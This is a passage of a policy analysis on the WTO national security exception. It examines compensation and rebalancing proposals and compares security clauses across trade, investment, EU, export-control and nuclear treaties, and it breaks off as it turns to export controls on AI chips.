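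Lester first sketched the idea in a 2018 blog post, *Rebalancing after National Security Measures*, which borrowed the compensation rules for safeguards. He had little hope of success, because members would have to amend the treaty. Lester and Zhu worked out more of the details a year later.

Lester and Zhu think security measures resemble safeguards more than ordinary regulations. When a government defends an environmental rule, the two sides usually disagree about whether it breaks the treaty, and the government may change the rule if it loses. With a safeguard, everyone knows that the government has withdrawn a concession and will not restore it soon, so the useful question is what its trading partners get in return. More than three years after Lester and Zhu wrote, the United States refused to comply with the steel rulings, which supports their view.

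Under the scheme, a government that restricted imports for security reasons would have to name three products or services on which it might lower its barriers as compensation. The scheme covers services because most countries have promised little there and so have more left to offer. If talks on compensation failed, the affected state could raise its own barriers by an equivalent amount. It could do so at once if the government had not mentioned security until litigation, but would have to wait six months to a year if the government had notified and explained the measure.

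The waiting period would give governments a reason to send notices, which many now fail to do. It would also give them up to a year without retaliation, which might be long enough for a government facing an election.

Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, want to bring the United States back into binding dispute settlement. Maruyama was once USTR's general counsel, and Wolff was a deputy director-general of the WTO. They believe that Washington will not return while panels can judge its security claims, and they consider three ways to stop panels from doing so:

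- **An opt-out.** A member could leave dispute settlement for security cases and would lose the right to bring such cases itself. Maruyama and Wolff reject this because nothing would limit how hard the affected states hit back.
- **A faster non-violation complaint.** The WTO's director-general would appoint a panel at once, and it would have 60 days to reach a preliminary finding on whether the measure harmed trade and by how much. The two sides would then negotiate, and if they failed, the affected state could retaliate.
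- **An automatic right.** The two sides would have about 60 days to agree on compensation. After that, the affected state could withdraw equivalent concessions without anyone's permission, and a panel would sit only if the invoking state complained that the response was excessive.

The automatic right is modeled on GATT Article XXVIII, which lets a member take back a tariff promise that no longer suits it. The member must first try to agree on compensation with the countries that would lose from the change. If they can't agree, those countries may take back promises of equal value. Maruyama and Wolff think members could start using the automatic right without amending any treaty, for instance through an arrangement among willing governments like the existing one for appeals.

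Lester liked the automatic right to rebalance best. In *Opt Outs, NVNI, or Automatic Rebalancing for National Security Disputes*, he worried that if members reopened the rules on non-violation complaints, their views would differ too much for them to reach consensus. He also doubted that the Biden administration would accept a version that made such complaints easier to win.

The administration did propose one, in December 2024, a few weeks before it left office. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* reproduces the main part of its paper, which contains four guidelines:

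1. The two sides agree to arbitration, and the arbitrator decides only how much the affected state has lost.
2. The affected state agrees not to challenge the use of the security exception.
3. The invoking state agrees not to contest the non-violation claim, provided that the affected state has not already retaliated.
4. The affected state may suspend tariff concessions up to the level that the arbitrator sets.

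The third guideline would remove the hardest part of an ordinary non-violation case, in which the complaining state must show that it could not have anticipated the measure. The fourth would settle whether the winner may retaliate, on which Lamp and Lester disagree. But the affected state would have to wait for the arbitrator before retaliating, and the guidelines set no deadline. Under Maruyama and Wolff's automatic right, the affected state could retaliate first, and any argument about the amount would come afterwards.

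The United States paired the guidelines with a request for an authoritative interpretation, which is a decision by the WTO's members on what a provision means. Under the WTO's founding agreement, adopting one takes three-quarters of the members, now 125 of 166, though in practice they look for consensus. The requested interpretation would make the exception fully self-judging for goods, services and intellectual property, so a panel could only note that a member had invoked it.

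The proposed interpretation would bind every panel, but the guidelines would work only if each side agreed to follow them. Lester asked how members would formalise the guidelines, and whether a government that cited security so often was ready for all the arbitrations that might follow.

In March 2026, the Trump administration asked for the interpretation again, in much the same terms. This time it argued that litigation over security is futile, because no government would or should withdraw a measure it considers necessary. Its section on essential security no longer mentioned non-violation claims, arbitration or suspension.

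The omission matters because others had taken the remedy seriously. The journal article *Resolving National Security-Related Disputes under the WTO Non-violation Remedy* notes that many people saw it as an important part of the American position on dispute settlement reform. In *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, Lester asks whether the Trump administration still considers non-violation claims the proper remedy and whether the guidelines are still on the table. The March paper does not withdraw the guidelines, and the treaty still allows non-violation claims.

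But adopting the interpretation alone could weaken even that remedy. It would apply in "any dispute" in which a member invokes the exception, including a non-violation complaint. An invoking state could therefore argue that the panel had to note the invocation and stop. The 2024 guidelines largely avoided this problem by sending the amount to an arbitrator under a separate agreement. Without them, the affected state would give up review and might get nothing in return.

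### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, Country A imposes a 25 per cent security tariff on machine tools from Country B, and A's imports of them fall from $4.0 billion a year to $2.5 billion. A and B follow the 2024 guidelines, so the arbitrator does not ask whether machine tools threaten national security.

WTO arbitrators usually compare actual trade with an estimate of what trade would have been without the measure. If imports would have stayed at $4.0 billion, the loss is $4.0 billion minus $2.5 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. B may cut its own imports from A by that amount. It could impose a prohibitive duty on goods of which it buys $1.5 billion a year from A, or a lower duty on a wider range of goods. For example, if B buys $5 billion of farm goods from A and a 20 per cent duty would reduce those purchases by 30 per cent, that duty would use up the whole allowance.

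In its 2025 notice on the metal tariffs, India used a different yardstick, the amount of duty collected. In the example, A collects 25 per cent of $2.5 billion, or $625 million, so B could collect $625 million on A's goods. Those duties might reduce trade by more or less than $1.5 billion, depending on how easily B's buyers can find other suppliers. The 2024 guidelines refer only to the "level of nullification or impairment", so the two sides could argue about which yardstick to use before they discussed the figures.

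A and B would almost certainly argue about how much trade there would have been without the tariff, since nobody can observe it. A might say that its factories were already ordering fewer machine tools because of a recession. B might reply that the market had been growing by 10 per cent a year.

| Estimate of yearly imports without the tariff | Actual imports | Level of suspension |
|---|---|---|
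| $3.2 billion (A's estimate) | $2.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $4.0 billion (no change from before) | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $4.4 billion (B's estimate) | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

B's estimate of trade is only about 38 per cent higher than A's, but it would allow nearly three times as much retaliation. The subtraction magnifies the disagreement, most of all when the tariff has removed only a small part of the trade. Economists on both sides could defend their estimates in good faith.

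Suppose the arbitrator settles on $3.6 billion, which makes the loss $1.1 billion. Under Maruyama and Wolff's automatic right, B would probably have started retaliating based on its own figure, taking $0.8 billion a year too much until a panel corrected it. Under the American guidelines, B would have taken nothing during the arbitration, and A would have had a reason to prolong it. Choosing between the two designs partly means deciding which side should bear the cost of an uncertain estimate.

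### What a price might achieve

The main argument for rebalancing is that governments would think harder about security measures if those measures also hurt their own economies. Maruyama and Wolff expect the prospect of automatic retaliation to discourage ill-considered claims. In the example, A's trade ministry could warn the cabinet that the tariff would cost A's own exporters roughly as much as it cost B's. Those exporters would probably make the same point more forcefully.

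A price might also separate sincere claims from insincere ones without anyone judging them. A government that fears sabotage of its power grid will accept $1.5 billion in lost exports, while one that mainly wants to please a steel town may decide the votes are not worth that much. The separation would be rough, because a government can value votes in a marginal district very highly.

The metal tariffs are a discouraging precedent, since the United States kept them for years despite retaliation in 2018 and raised them further in 2025. Supporters of automatic rebalancing can rightly reply that the 2018 retaliation had a doubtful legal basis and came after the decision to impose the tariffs, so it was not the predictable consequence they have in mind. But by 2025 the United States had good reason to expect retaliation.

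The argument from speed is stronger. Maruyama and Wolff estimate that a full WTO case takes three to five years, including the appeal, the time allowed for compliance, a likely second dispute about whether the loser has complied, and arbitration over the amount of retaliation. B's exporters would lose $6 billion in sales if B had to wait four years to respond, but about $250 million if it could respond after 60 days. These figures leave out the possibility of an appeal into the void, after which B might never get permission to retaliate.

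Rebalancing would also avoid a ruling on the invoking state's security claims. Maruyama and Wolff observe that governments tend to stand by a measure once they have justified it on security grounds, even dubious ones. They also object that the panels' reasoning favoured Russia over the United States, whose labelling rule was relatively mild. Under automatic rebalancing, Ukraine could have withdrawn benefits equal to its lost transit trade, and no panel would have ruled in Russia's favour.

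### What a price would miss

A rich state could treat the lost trade as a fee for keeping a measure it merely liked, because what a government is willing to pay depends on what it can afford as well as on how worried it is. Losing $1.5 billion in exports would hardly matter to an economy of $20 trillion, but it would equal 7.5 per cent of yearly output in an economy of $20 billion. The poorer country might therefore give up a measure it needed.

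The reply is that powerful states already do as they please and face no consequences under the rules, so automatic rebalancing would probably improve on the present system. It would be worse than a system in which governments obeyed panel rulings, but the United States has shown no interest in returning to one on security questions.

Going without a verdict also has drawbacks. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* points out that the same action can serve essential security or protect domestic producers, so outsiders may mistake either purpose for the other. Under automatic rebalancing, no one would try to tell these cases apart. Sweden's footwear quotas would have been treated the same as an arms embargo, and no ruling would have discouraged the next government from trying something similar. Smaller states, which seem to care more about losing a case, might then rely on the exception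 more often.

Governments with good reasons for restricting trade would face rebalancing too. Under such a rule, Argentina could have demanded compensation in 1982 for the import ban that the EEC imposed in response to Argentina's invasion of the Falklands. None of the proposals makes an exception for a state that is defending itself or an ally. A new rule could deny rebalancing to aggressors, but somebody would then have to decide who the aggressor was, and the proposals are meant to avoid that kind of judgment.

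Small states would also gain little, as the case of Antigua and Barbuda suggests. In 2003 the Caribbean country complained that American bans on online gambling kept its betting companies out of a market the United States had promised to open. The United States defended the bans as protecting public morals, not security, and lost in 2005. When it did not comply, WTO arbitrators had to estimate Antigua's annual loss. Antigua claimed $3.44 billion, and the United States said it was no more than $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set it at $21 million.

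Most of the gap came from the kind of estimate that A and B dispute in the example. Antigua assumed that, without the breach, the United States would have opened its whole online gambling market, while a majority of the arbitrators assumed it would have opened only remote betting on horse races.

Antigua bought so little from the United States that retaliating with trade barriers would have hurt its own consumers more than American exporters. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend its intellectual property obligations up to the value of the award, for instance by no longer protecting American copyrights. WTO members gave formal permission in January 2013, but years later Antigua was still asking Washington for a settlement. The 2024 guidelines would have given Antigua even less, because they allow a state to suspend only tariff concessions.

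Compensation would suit a small state better than retaliation, because its exporters would gain a market, whereas retaliation would raise prices for its consumers. Lester and Zhu also prefer compensation. But a large state has little reason to offer much if the small state's retaliation would barely affect it.

Retaliation can also escalate. If B matches A's $1.5 billion cut, the balance is restored, but the two countries trade $3 billion less than before. A might then declare that B's duties threaten its security and impose another tariff. Under Maruyama and Wolff's automatic right, a panel could check whether B's response was excessive, but it could not review A's second security claim. B could only match the new tariff again. Lester and Zhu argue that an agreed procedure would keep trade wars from escalating, and it probably would if both sides mainly wanted to limit the damage. But two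 hostile governments could follow the procedure at every step and still end up with very little trade.

A compromise would let the affected state choose in each case. A government that mainly wanted a public finding could ask a panel to review the security claim, and one that wanted a quick response could give up the right to a review and rebalance. The four American guidelines would fit such a system quite well, but the interpretation would not, because it would rule out the review option.

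### Yaoundé and after

The WTO's members did not consider these proposals at their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The official who led the preparatory talks had limited those talks to decision-making, development and fair competition. *Reform facilitator's report sparks alarm as key issues left off the table* (Kanth, 2025) lists dispute settlement reform and unilateral actions among the subjects left out. The United States submitted its paper only three days before the conference opened.

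The European Union had set out its position in a paper in January. It wants dispute settlement to be effective, so that members do not resort to unilateral action, and the system to be flexible enough to accommodate different "security preferences". The paper's main text does not discuss Article XXI. In the Russian transit case the EU argued that panels can review the exception, although in 1982 the EEC had told GATT that its embargo on Argentina needed "neither notification, justification nor approval".

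The EU calls the existing rules for renegotiating tariffs cumbersome and wants governments to be able to adjust tariffs faster when a sector or supply chain is under threat. Maruyama and Wolff modelled their automatic right to rebalance on those rules. The EU might therefore accept quicker rebalancing, but nothing in its paper suggests that it would give up panel review in return.

In a February 2026 paper, China warned that "abuse of security exceptions" was eroding the foundation of the trading system, Kanth reports. China wants a fully working dispute settlement system and regards equal treatment of all members as the bedrock of the WTO. The paper did not name the United States, but under the American interpretation, no panel would be able to review the conduct China complains of. An unnamed official told Kanth that the change was "seemingly dangerous" because it would justify any American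 action.

Ministers in Yaoundé could not agree even on a one-page reform statement and a plan for further talks. According to *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (Spisak, 2026), the immediate cause was a dispute over customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as streamed films. The United States wanted a longer extension of the ban on such duties, Brazil and Turkey blocked it, and the United States then refused to endorse the reform text. India also opposed a substantive work plan. The WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14* gives a more hopeful account, in which members came close to endorsing the text. But Spisak notes that the growing overlap between trade and security barely came up, so even a successful conference would probably have left Article XXI unchanged.

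The talks have since returned to Geneva without a breakthrough. After the conference, the EU proposed that members check whether the existing exceptions to equal treatment leave enough room for economic security and resilient supply chains. At the General Council meeting in July 2026, China's ambassador urged caution on such basic questions and warned against changing the rules "to legitimize inconsistencies". The EU and the United States both want more room for security measures, while China considers that room part of the problem. An interpretation therefore looks unlikely to get the 125 votes it needs, let alone consensus.

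A smaller group could still try rebalancing among its own members. In Yaoundé, 66 countries, including China and the EU members but not the United States, agreed to apply new rules on digital trade to one another after India blocked the formal route. The American paper of March 2026 similarly suggests temporary agreements that a group of members would test for about five years before asking the rest to accept them. Maruyama and Wolff's arrangement would fit that format, but it would achieve little without the United States, whose measures prompted most of the proposals. The Trump administration has not said whether it would accept retaliation in exchange for self-judgment.

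## How do other treaties write the clause?

Governments can write a different security exception into their own agreements without waiting for 125 WTO members to agree on one. *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception* (Van den Bossche and Akpofure, 2020) reports a database search that found 291 regional and preferential trade agreements with a security exception. Most follow GATT's wording, but some important ones do not.

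The table compares clauses from several kinds of agreement:

- **Trade:** the USMCA between the United States, Mexico and Canada; the CPTPP, which links countries around the Pacific; RCEP, whose members include China, Japan and Australia; and the US–Peru agreement of 2006.
- **Investment:** India's treaties with Mauritius and Germany.
- **Regional integration:** the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).
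- **Weapons and sensitive goods:** the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Clause | Who judges | Circumstances listed | Notice and talks | Who reviews | What others may do in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA Art. 32.2 and CPTPP Art. 29.2 | The invoking state | None | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| RCEP Art. 17.13 | The invoking state judges necessity; the list is open to dispute, as in GATT | GATT's list, plus infrastructure and national emergency | None | Not stated | Not stated |
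| RCEP Arts. 12.14–12.15, on servers and data | The invoking state | None | None | Nobody | They may not dispute the measure |
| US–Peru Art. 22.2 | The invoking state | None | None | A tribunal, which must accept the invocation | Not stated |
| India's treaties with Mauritius and Germany | The tribunal | None | None | The tribunal | Investors may claim damages if the defence fails |
| TFEU Arts. 346–348 | The state, within limits that the court enforces | Arms; war, threat of war, serious unrest, peacekeeping duties | Talks among members; joint examination with the Commission | The EU's Court of Justice | They may go straight to the court |
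| Wassenaar Arrangement | Each government | None | Reports of refused licences and of approvals that undercut them | Nobody | They make their own licensing decisions |
| NPT Art. X | The withdrawing state | "Extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject | Three months, with reasons | Not stated | Not stated |

### Clauses without a list

USMCA Article 32.2 lets a party apply "measures that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023). It does not mention war, arms or nuclear materials, which GATT Article XXI lists. CPTPP Article 29.2 uses the same operative words as the USMCA (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Exceptions and General Provisions*). Van den Bossche and Akpofure count the CPTPP clause among those worded very similarly to Article XXI. Its opening words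 are similar, but it also omits the list.

The omission would have mattered in the steel and marking cases, which the United States lost at the WTO because the panels found no emergency. Under Article 32.2, Canada or Mexico couldn't argue that there was no emergency. They could still question Washington's good faith or whether the tariff plausibly protects its security, but a steel tariff would probably survive both objections, since steel mills supply the armed forces.

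*Any CUSMA Extension Should Close that National Security Loophole*, from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, argues that the United States forced its neighbours to give up the WTO's limiting words in 2018. American pressure probably mattered, but Canada had already accepted the same wording in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. After the United States left that agreement in 2017, the eleven remaining governments kept the clause in its successor, the CPTPP, perhaps because they wanted the same freedom for themselves.

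These governments accept much tighter conditions on other emergency measures. A USMCA member that restricts payments abroad during a financial crisis must notify the others in writing within 30 days and explain why. It must also publish the measure, start consultations promptly, and set out a timetable or conditions for lifting it. The measure may last a year and can be extended for one more year in exceptional circumstances.

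The CPTPP allows 18 months for a similar restriction, then extensions of a year at a time. The other parties can together stop an extension without going to court. If more than half of all the parties object in writing within 30 days that the extended restriction is needlessly harmful, excessive or a way to avoid economic adjustment, the government must remove or correct it within 90 days. Neither agreement has a similar procedure for security measures.

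The USMCA's exception for Canadian cultural industries is also a working model of rebalancing. Canada may favour its own film, music and publishing companies, but another member may respond with a measure "of equivalent commercial effect". If Canada restricted American magazines and cost their publishers $50 million a year, the United States could raise tariffs on Canadian furniture by enough to cost its makers about the same. A panel could decide only whether Canada's measure concerned a cultural industry and whether the response was equivalent.

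This is close to the automatic right that Maruyama and Wolff propose for security measures, and the same three governments agreed to it in the same chapter as Article 32.2. It shows that governments can draft a right to rebalance without a finding of breach. It is harder to tell from the text whether it restrains anyone, since a government may hold back for domestic reasons or have no plans to use the exception.

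Other clauses let a government decide what is necessary but include a condition to prevent abuse. Under the CPTPP, New Zealand may adopt measures it "deems necessary" to treat Māori more favourably, provided that it does not use them for unjustified discrimination or disguised trade protection. The USMCA sets a similar condition for measures that fulfil legal duties to Indigenous peoples. GATT's drafters separated this kind of condition from the security exception in 1947, and the CPTPP and USMCA also leave it out of their security exceptions.

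### When one state's judgment becomes another's duty

The reciprocal trade agreements the United States began signing in October 2025 treat security claims differently. Under the agreement with Malaysia, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons, Malaysia must adopt a measure with equivalent restrictive effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. Unlike an ordinary exception, this clause can require Malaysia to restrict trade with a country it does not consider a threat.

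The signed agreement enters into force only after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their domestic procedures. The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 also weakened the bargain, because Malaysia had negotiated under the threat of tariffs based on the 1977 emergency law. The promise to align is therefore poor evidence of how governments would behave under such a clause.

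There are calls for similar alignment within North America, but the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Economic Security* (2026), kept by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, had found no such amendment in force by 18 October 2026.

### Adding to the list

Article 17.13 of RCEP keeps GATT's list and adds services supplied to a military establishment and materials for nuclear fusion (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *General Provisions and Exceptions*). It also covers action to protect critical public infrastructure, such as communications, power and water, whether publicly or privately owned. The clause on emergencies also includes a "national emergency".

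That last addition would help a government that bans exports of medical masks during a pandemic, because the government could cite a national emergency at home. A panel that followed the split reading could still check whether the emergency existed, but the government would have a much easier case than at the WTO.

RCEP's infrastructure clause could be broader still. The ASEAN–Hong Kong trade agreement refers to attempts "intended to disable or degrade" infrastructure (Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, *AHKFTA Chapter 11*), but RCEP has no such wording. A government could therefore invoke RCEP's clause over poor-quality imported water pumps, even if nobody was trying to sabotage the water supply.

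An investment agreement among the Southeast Asian states of ASEAN goes further by introducing its list with "including but not limited to". A tribunal could use the examples to understand what essential security means, but a measure would not have to match any of them to qualify for the exception. The United States would like GATT's list to work the same way.

The ASEAN–Hong Kong agreement requires a government to inform the others promptly and "to the fullest extent possible" of its security measures and of when they end. GATS contains a similarly worded duty. RCEP's security article has no equivalent, although another article requires members to answer questions about laws and rules that may affect the agreement. A government could still withhold information it considers sensitive.

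RCEP is most permissive on digital trade. Its members promise not to make companies use local servers as a condition of doing business, and not to block business data from crossing borders. The exception to both promises, in the World Trade Institute's *Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement* (2020), lets a government take any measure that it considers necessary for its essential security and provides that "such measures shall not be disputed by other Parties."

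The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *RCEP's Airtight Data Localization Security Exception* (2021) takes this to mean that the other parties may not even object in bilateral talks. That seems too strict in practice, since a trade minister can always complain informally. But it is a natural reading of "disputed", and it would rule out requests for consultations, the one remedy that even a fully self-judging exception usually leaves.

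The clause matters for computing because its definition of "computing facilities" covers commercial servers and storage devices. If a member cited security to require foreign cloud companies to keep their servers in its territory, other members could not formally contest the requirement under those articles. They might still have claims under the chapters on services or investment, where RCEP's ordinary security exception applies.

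### A footnote addressed to the judges

The United States tried to settle the question of review in its agreement with Peru. The World Trade Institute's *Peru* (2006) reproduces the security exception, which does not list the circumstances it covers, and a footnote to it. Under the footnote, if a party invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal or panel "shall find that the exception applies". Another article makes footnotes an integral part of the treaty, so this one has the force of treaty text.

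USTR's *U.S.-Peru TPA Protects U.S. Ports* (2007) assured readers that Washington would have what it wanted: no tribunal could second-guess its view of what American security required, in ports or elsewhere. The concern was partly hypothetical. The United States did not yet have to let Peruvian companies provide landside services at its ports, because Peru did not open its own port services to American companies on comparable terms.

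A tribunal has since interpreted the same footnote in the US–Colombia agreement. Colombian authorities had seized a luxury property development owned by American investors, citing its past links to organised crime. When the investors claimed compensation, Colombia invoked the security exception and argued that the tribunal had to accept this without review.

The award, ICSID's *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), favoured Colombia, but only after the tribunal had reviewed its claim. According to Kapasi's *Climate Change as a Security Interest*, the tribunal reasoned that the footnote did not expressly remove its power to make a legal assessment. It also feared that an unreviewable exception would become "an omnipotent tool at a State's disposal". It therefore asked whether Colombia had acted in good faith and whether the seizure could plausibly serve the fight against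 organised crime. Colombia met this test easily because the measures only had to be capable of serving that purpose "on their face".

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the footnote. "Shall find that the exception applies" leaves a tribunal only one possible finding, and USTR had publicly described the identical words that way 17 years earlier. The best defence of the tribunal is that a dishonest invocation may not count as an invocation. The review also did Colombia no harm, but a tribunal might find it much harder to justify ignoring the footnote in order to rule against a government.

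ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, scheduled a hearing on annulling the award for 4 and 5 May 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment* reports that both sides in *Riverside Coffee v. Nicaragua*, a later case under the American trade agreement with Central America, accepted that the tribunal could review good faith. This suggests that at least some governments expect light review even when the clause contains the words "it considers".

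Drafters can exclude review more explicitly. India and Singapore agreed in 2005 to interpret their exception according to an exchange of letters on "non-justiciability". Kapasi knows of no tribunal that has ruled on such wording, and doubts that one would accept an invocation without any scrutiny. But a tribunal that read the Colombian footnote narrowly because it did not expressly ban review would have trouble reading an express ban just as narrowly.

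### One Indian decision, two awards

Investment treaties let foreign investors sue a government directly for damages, so tribunals have had more chances to apply security exceptions. Many older clauses lack the words "it considers", so the tribunal decides for itself whether a measure was necessary.

Argentina relied on one of these clauses when American investors sued over its emergency measures in the financial crisis of the early 2000s. Tribunals accepted that an economic collapse could threaten essential security, but they disagreed about the test. The *Sempra* tribunal borrowed a strict rule from general international law, under which the measures had to be the only way to protect the country from a grave and imminent danger, and found that Argentina failed it. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal applied the treaty's own, less demanding clause and accepted the defence for most of the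 claims. One tribunal's award does not bind another, so both results could stand, but a review committee later annulled the *Sempra* award.

Two treaty claims over a single Indian government decision had different results. In 2005 Antrix, a state-owned company, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to Devas, an Indian company with foreign investors. The government had the contract annulled in 2011, citing the needs of the armed forces and several civilian public services. Investors from Mauritius sued under one treaty, and the German company Deutsche Telekom sued under another.

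The Devas tribunal attributed 60 per cent of the decision to essential security and reduced the damages, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal rejected the security defence. If the investors in each case had lost $100 million, those in Devas would have received about $40 million and those in Deutsche Telekom the full amount.

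The treaties' wording is part of the explanation. The Mauritius treaty protects action "directed to" essential security interests, so the purpose of the decision mattered most. The German treaty protects restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for those interests, so India had to show that it needed to annul the contract. But the tribunals also treated India's mixed motives differently. One divided the decision into a security part and a civilian part, while the other doubted, because of the mixed motives, that security required the annulment.

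Dividing a measure this way has some appeal, because most security measures have more than one purpose and a tribunal that must accept or reject the whole defence will often misdescribe them. India had to pay for the part of its decision that served other ends. However, evidence about a cabinet's motives is unlikely to support a figure as precise as 60 per cent, and neither treaty mentions apportionment.

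Neither award led India to restore the contract. Investment tribunals usually award money, and by then the government had long since decided how to use the spectrum. A large award might still make a finance ministry more careful next time, though there is little direct evidence of this. Changes in treaty drafting are easier to see. Kapasi finds that new investment agreements almost always include self-judging language, and India is among the governments that favour it. Governments may have learned from these cases to protect their discretion rather than use it less.

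Chip companies have begun to make similar claims. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, over alleged transfers of European assets and technology. Wingtech has given notice of a dispute under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands.

### The European Union's court

The EU's investment agreements with other countries tend to follow GATS closely, as the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law notes. The EU's separate system for its own members is the only one in the table that combines a broad exception with a permanent court that governments normally obey.

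TFEU Article 346 lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security. A member may also take measures "it considers necessary" relating to the production of or trade in arms, as long as they do not distort competition in civilian goods. A list that governments drew up in 1958 defines which products count as arms. So a member could buy tanks from a domestic factory without inviting foreign bids, but it could not use the exception to favour the same factory's tractors.

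Article 347 covers war, serious international tension that threatens war, grave internal unrest and duties to maintain international peace. It requires governments to consult each other so that a member's emergency measures do not disrupt the common market. If measures under either article distort competition, Article 348 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to examine with the government how to adjust them to the ordinary rules. The Commission or another member can also go directly to the Court of Justice if it believes a government is misusing the exception. The court rules in closed session.

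The closed hearing keeps a government's secrets from the public but not necessarily from the opposing government, so it works best among allies, such as most EU members.

The best-known test came in February 1994, when Greece imposed a trade embargo on the newly independent Republic of Macedonia, mainly over the country's name and symbols. The Commission went directly to the court, which refused to suspend the embargo while the case continued. Advocate General Francis Jacobs, an adviser to the court, then recommended rejecting the complaint because judges had few standards for deciding whether Greece faced a threat of war. Greece lifted the embargo in October 1995 after the two countries reached an interim agreement, and the Commission dropped the case.

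The court has been much firmer about taxes and customs duties. In 1999 it rejected Spain's claim that its armed forces needed a tax exemption for arms. In December 2009 it ruled against several governments that had not paid customs duties on imported military equipment. The governments relied on the arms exception, which contains the words "it considers necessary", but the court still required them to prove that they needed it. This requirement is considerably stricter than the WTO's plausibility test.

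These rulings are the best evidence in any of these systems that review can limit a security exception, because the governments accepted the court's authority and owed the money. They are weaker evidence about real emergencies, because customs duties can be paid later and no government thinks its survival depends on a tax exemption. The members also share a budget, a parliament and a large body of law, which the parties to a treaty between rivals would not have.

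### Export controls without a treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996, two years after the end of CoCom, through which Western governments had coordinated their Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. Its 42 participants, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Dual-use goods, such as advanced chips and machine tools, have both civilian and military applications.

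The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it needs no security exception because each government keeps full discretion over its export licences. Participants cannot block one another's exports, unlike CoCom members, who could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc.

Participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement must report licences they have refused for destinations outside the group. For more sensitive dual-use goods, they report each refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. Another participant may still approve the same sale, but if it does so within three years of the refusal, it must tell all the others within 60 days of the approval.

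For example, suppose Japan refuses to license a precision machine tool for a foreign research institute in January, and Italy approves an essentially identical sale in June. Italy must report its approval by August. The machine may have shipped by then, so the report is of little use for stopping that sale. But Italy's officials will know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to Japan, and they may ask what Japan knew about the buyer.

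The notices could change decisions with fairly little effort and without any argument about what essential security means. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because governments keep the notices confidential and a sale prevented by one leaves no public trace. The design also depends on participants wanting roughly the same controls, since a government can openly undercut another without breaking any rule.

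### Leaving the treaty altogether

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no exception that would let a non-nuclear member build a weapon in an emergency and remain in the treaty. Article X instead lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events. The withdrawing state makes the decision itself, but the notice gives others time to respond before its obligations end.

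North Korea has invoked the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty twice. It joined the treaty in 1985, and by early 1993 international inspectors suspected that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared and asked to inspect two more sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced its withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and alleging bias among the inspectors. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. An agreement in 1994 then froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

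North Korea's case is good evidence that a notice period can be useful. The period gave negotiators a deadline, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal just before it expired. The notice alone would probably have achieved little, since the United States also had to offer something North Korea wanted. North Korea may have announced the withdrawal partly to start talks with the United States.

North Korea's second attempt to withdraw exposed a gap in the treaty's drafting. The 1994 agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension of its earlier withdrawal. It claimed that only one day of the original notice period remained, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

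Article X does not provide for suspending a notice, so it does not specify whether the three months should start again. Many governments thought North Korea had to give a new notice and new reasons. But the other parties never agreed on North Korea's status, and the question mattered much less in practice once the full three months had passed anyway. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal, which it has not done.

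A clearer rule on notice would have delayed North Korea's withdrawal by at most another three months. The larger gap was that Article X did not require North Korea to give up the plutonium and equipment it had acquired as a member.

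## Does Article XXI cover export controls on AI chips?

No treaty on computing power is in force yet, so a government that restricts exports of AI chips has to defend the restrictions under the trade agreements it has already signed. Article XXI probably covers a ban on sales to a military rival, though the legal case is weaker than many governments assume. The case is weaker still for a licence requirement that applies worldwide, and very weak for a licence that buyers can pay for.

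### What each side restricts

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and on products made abroad with American technology in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS confirmed in guidance of May 2026 that the chip controls also apply to companies outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026).

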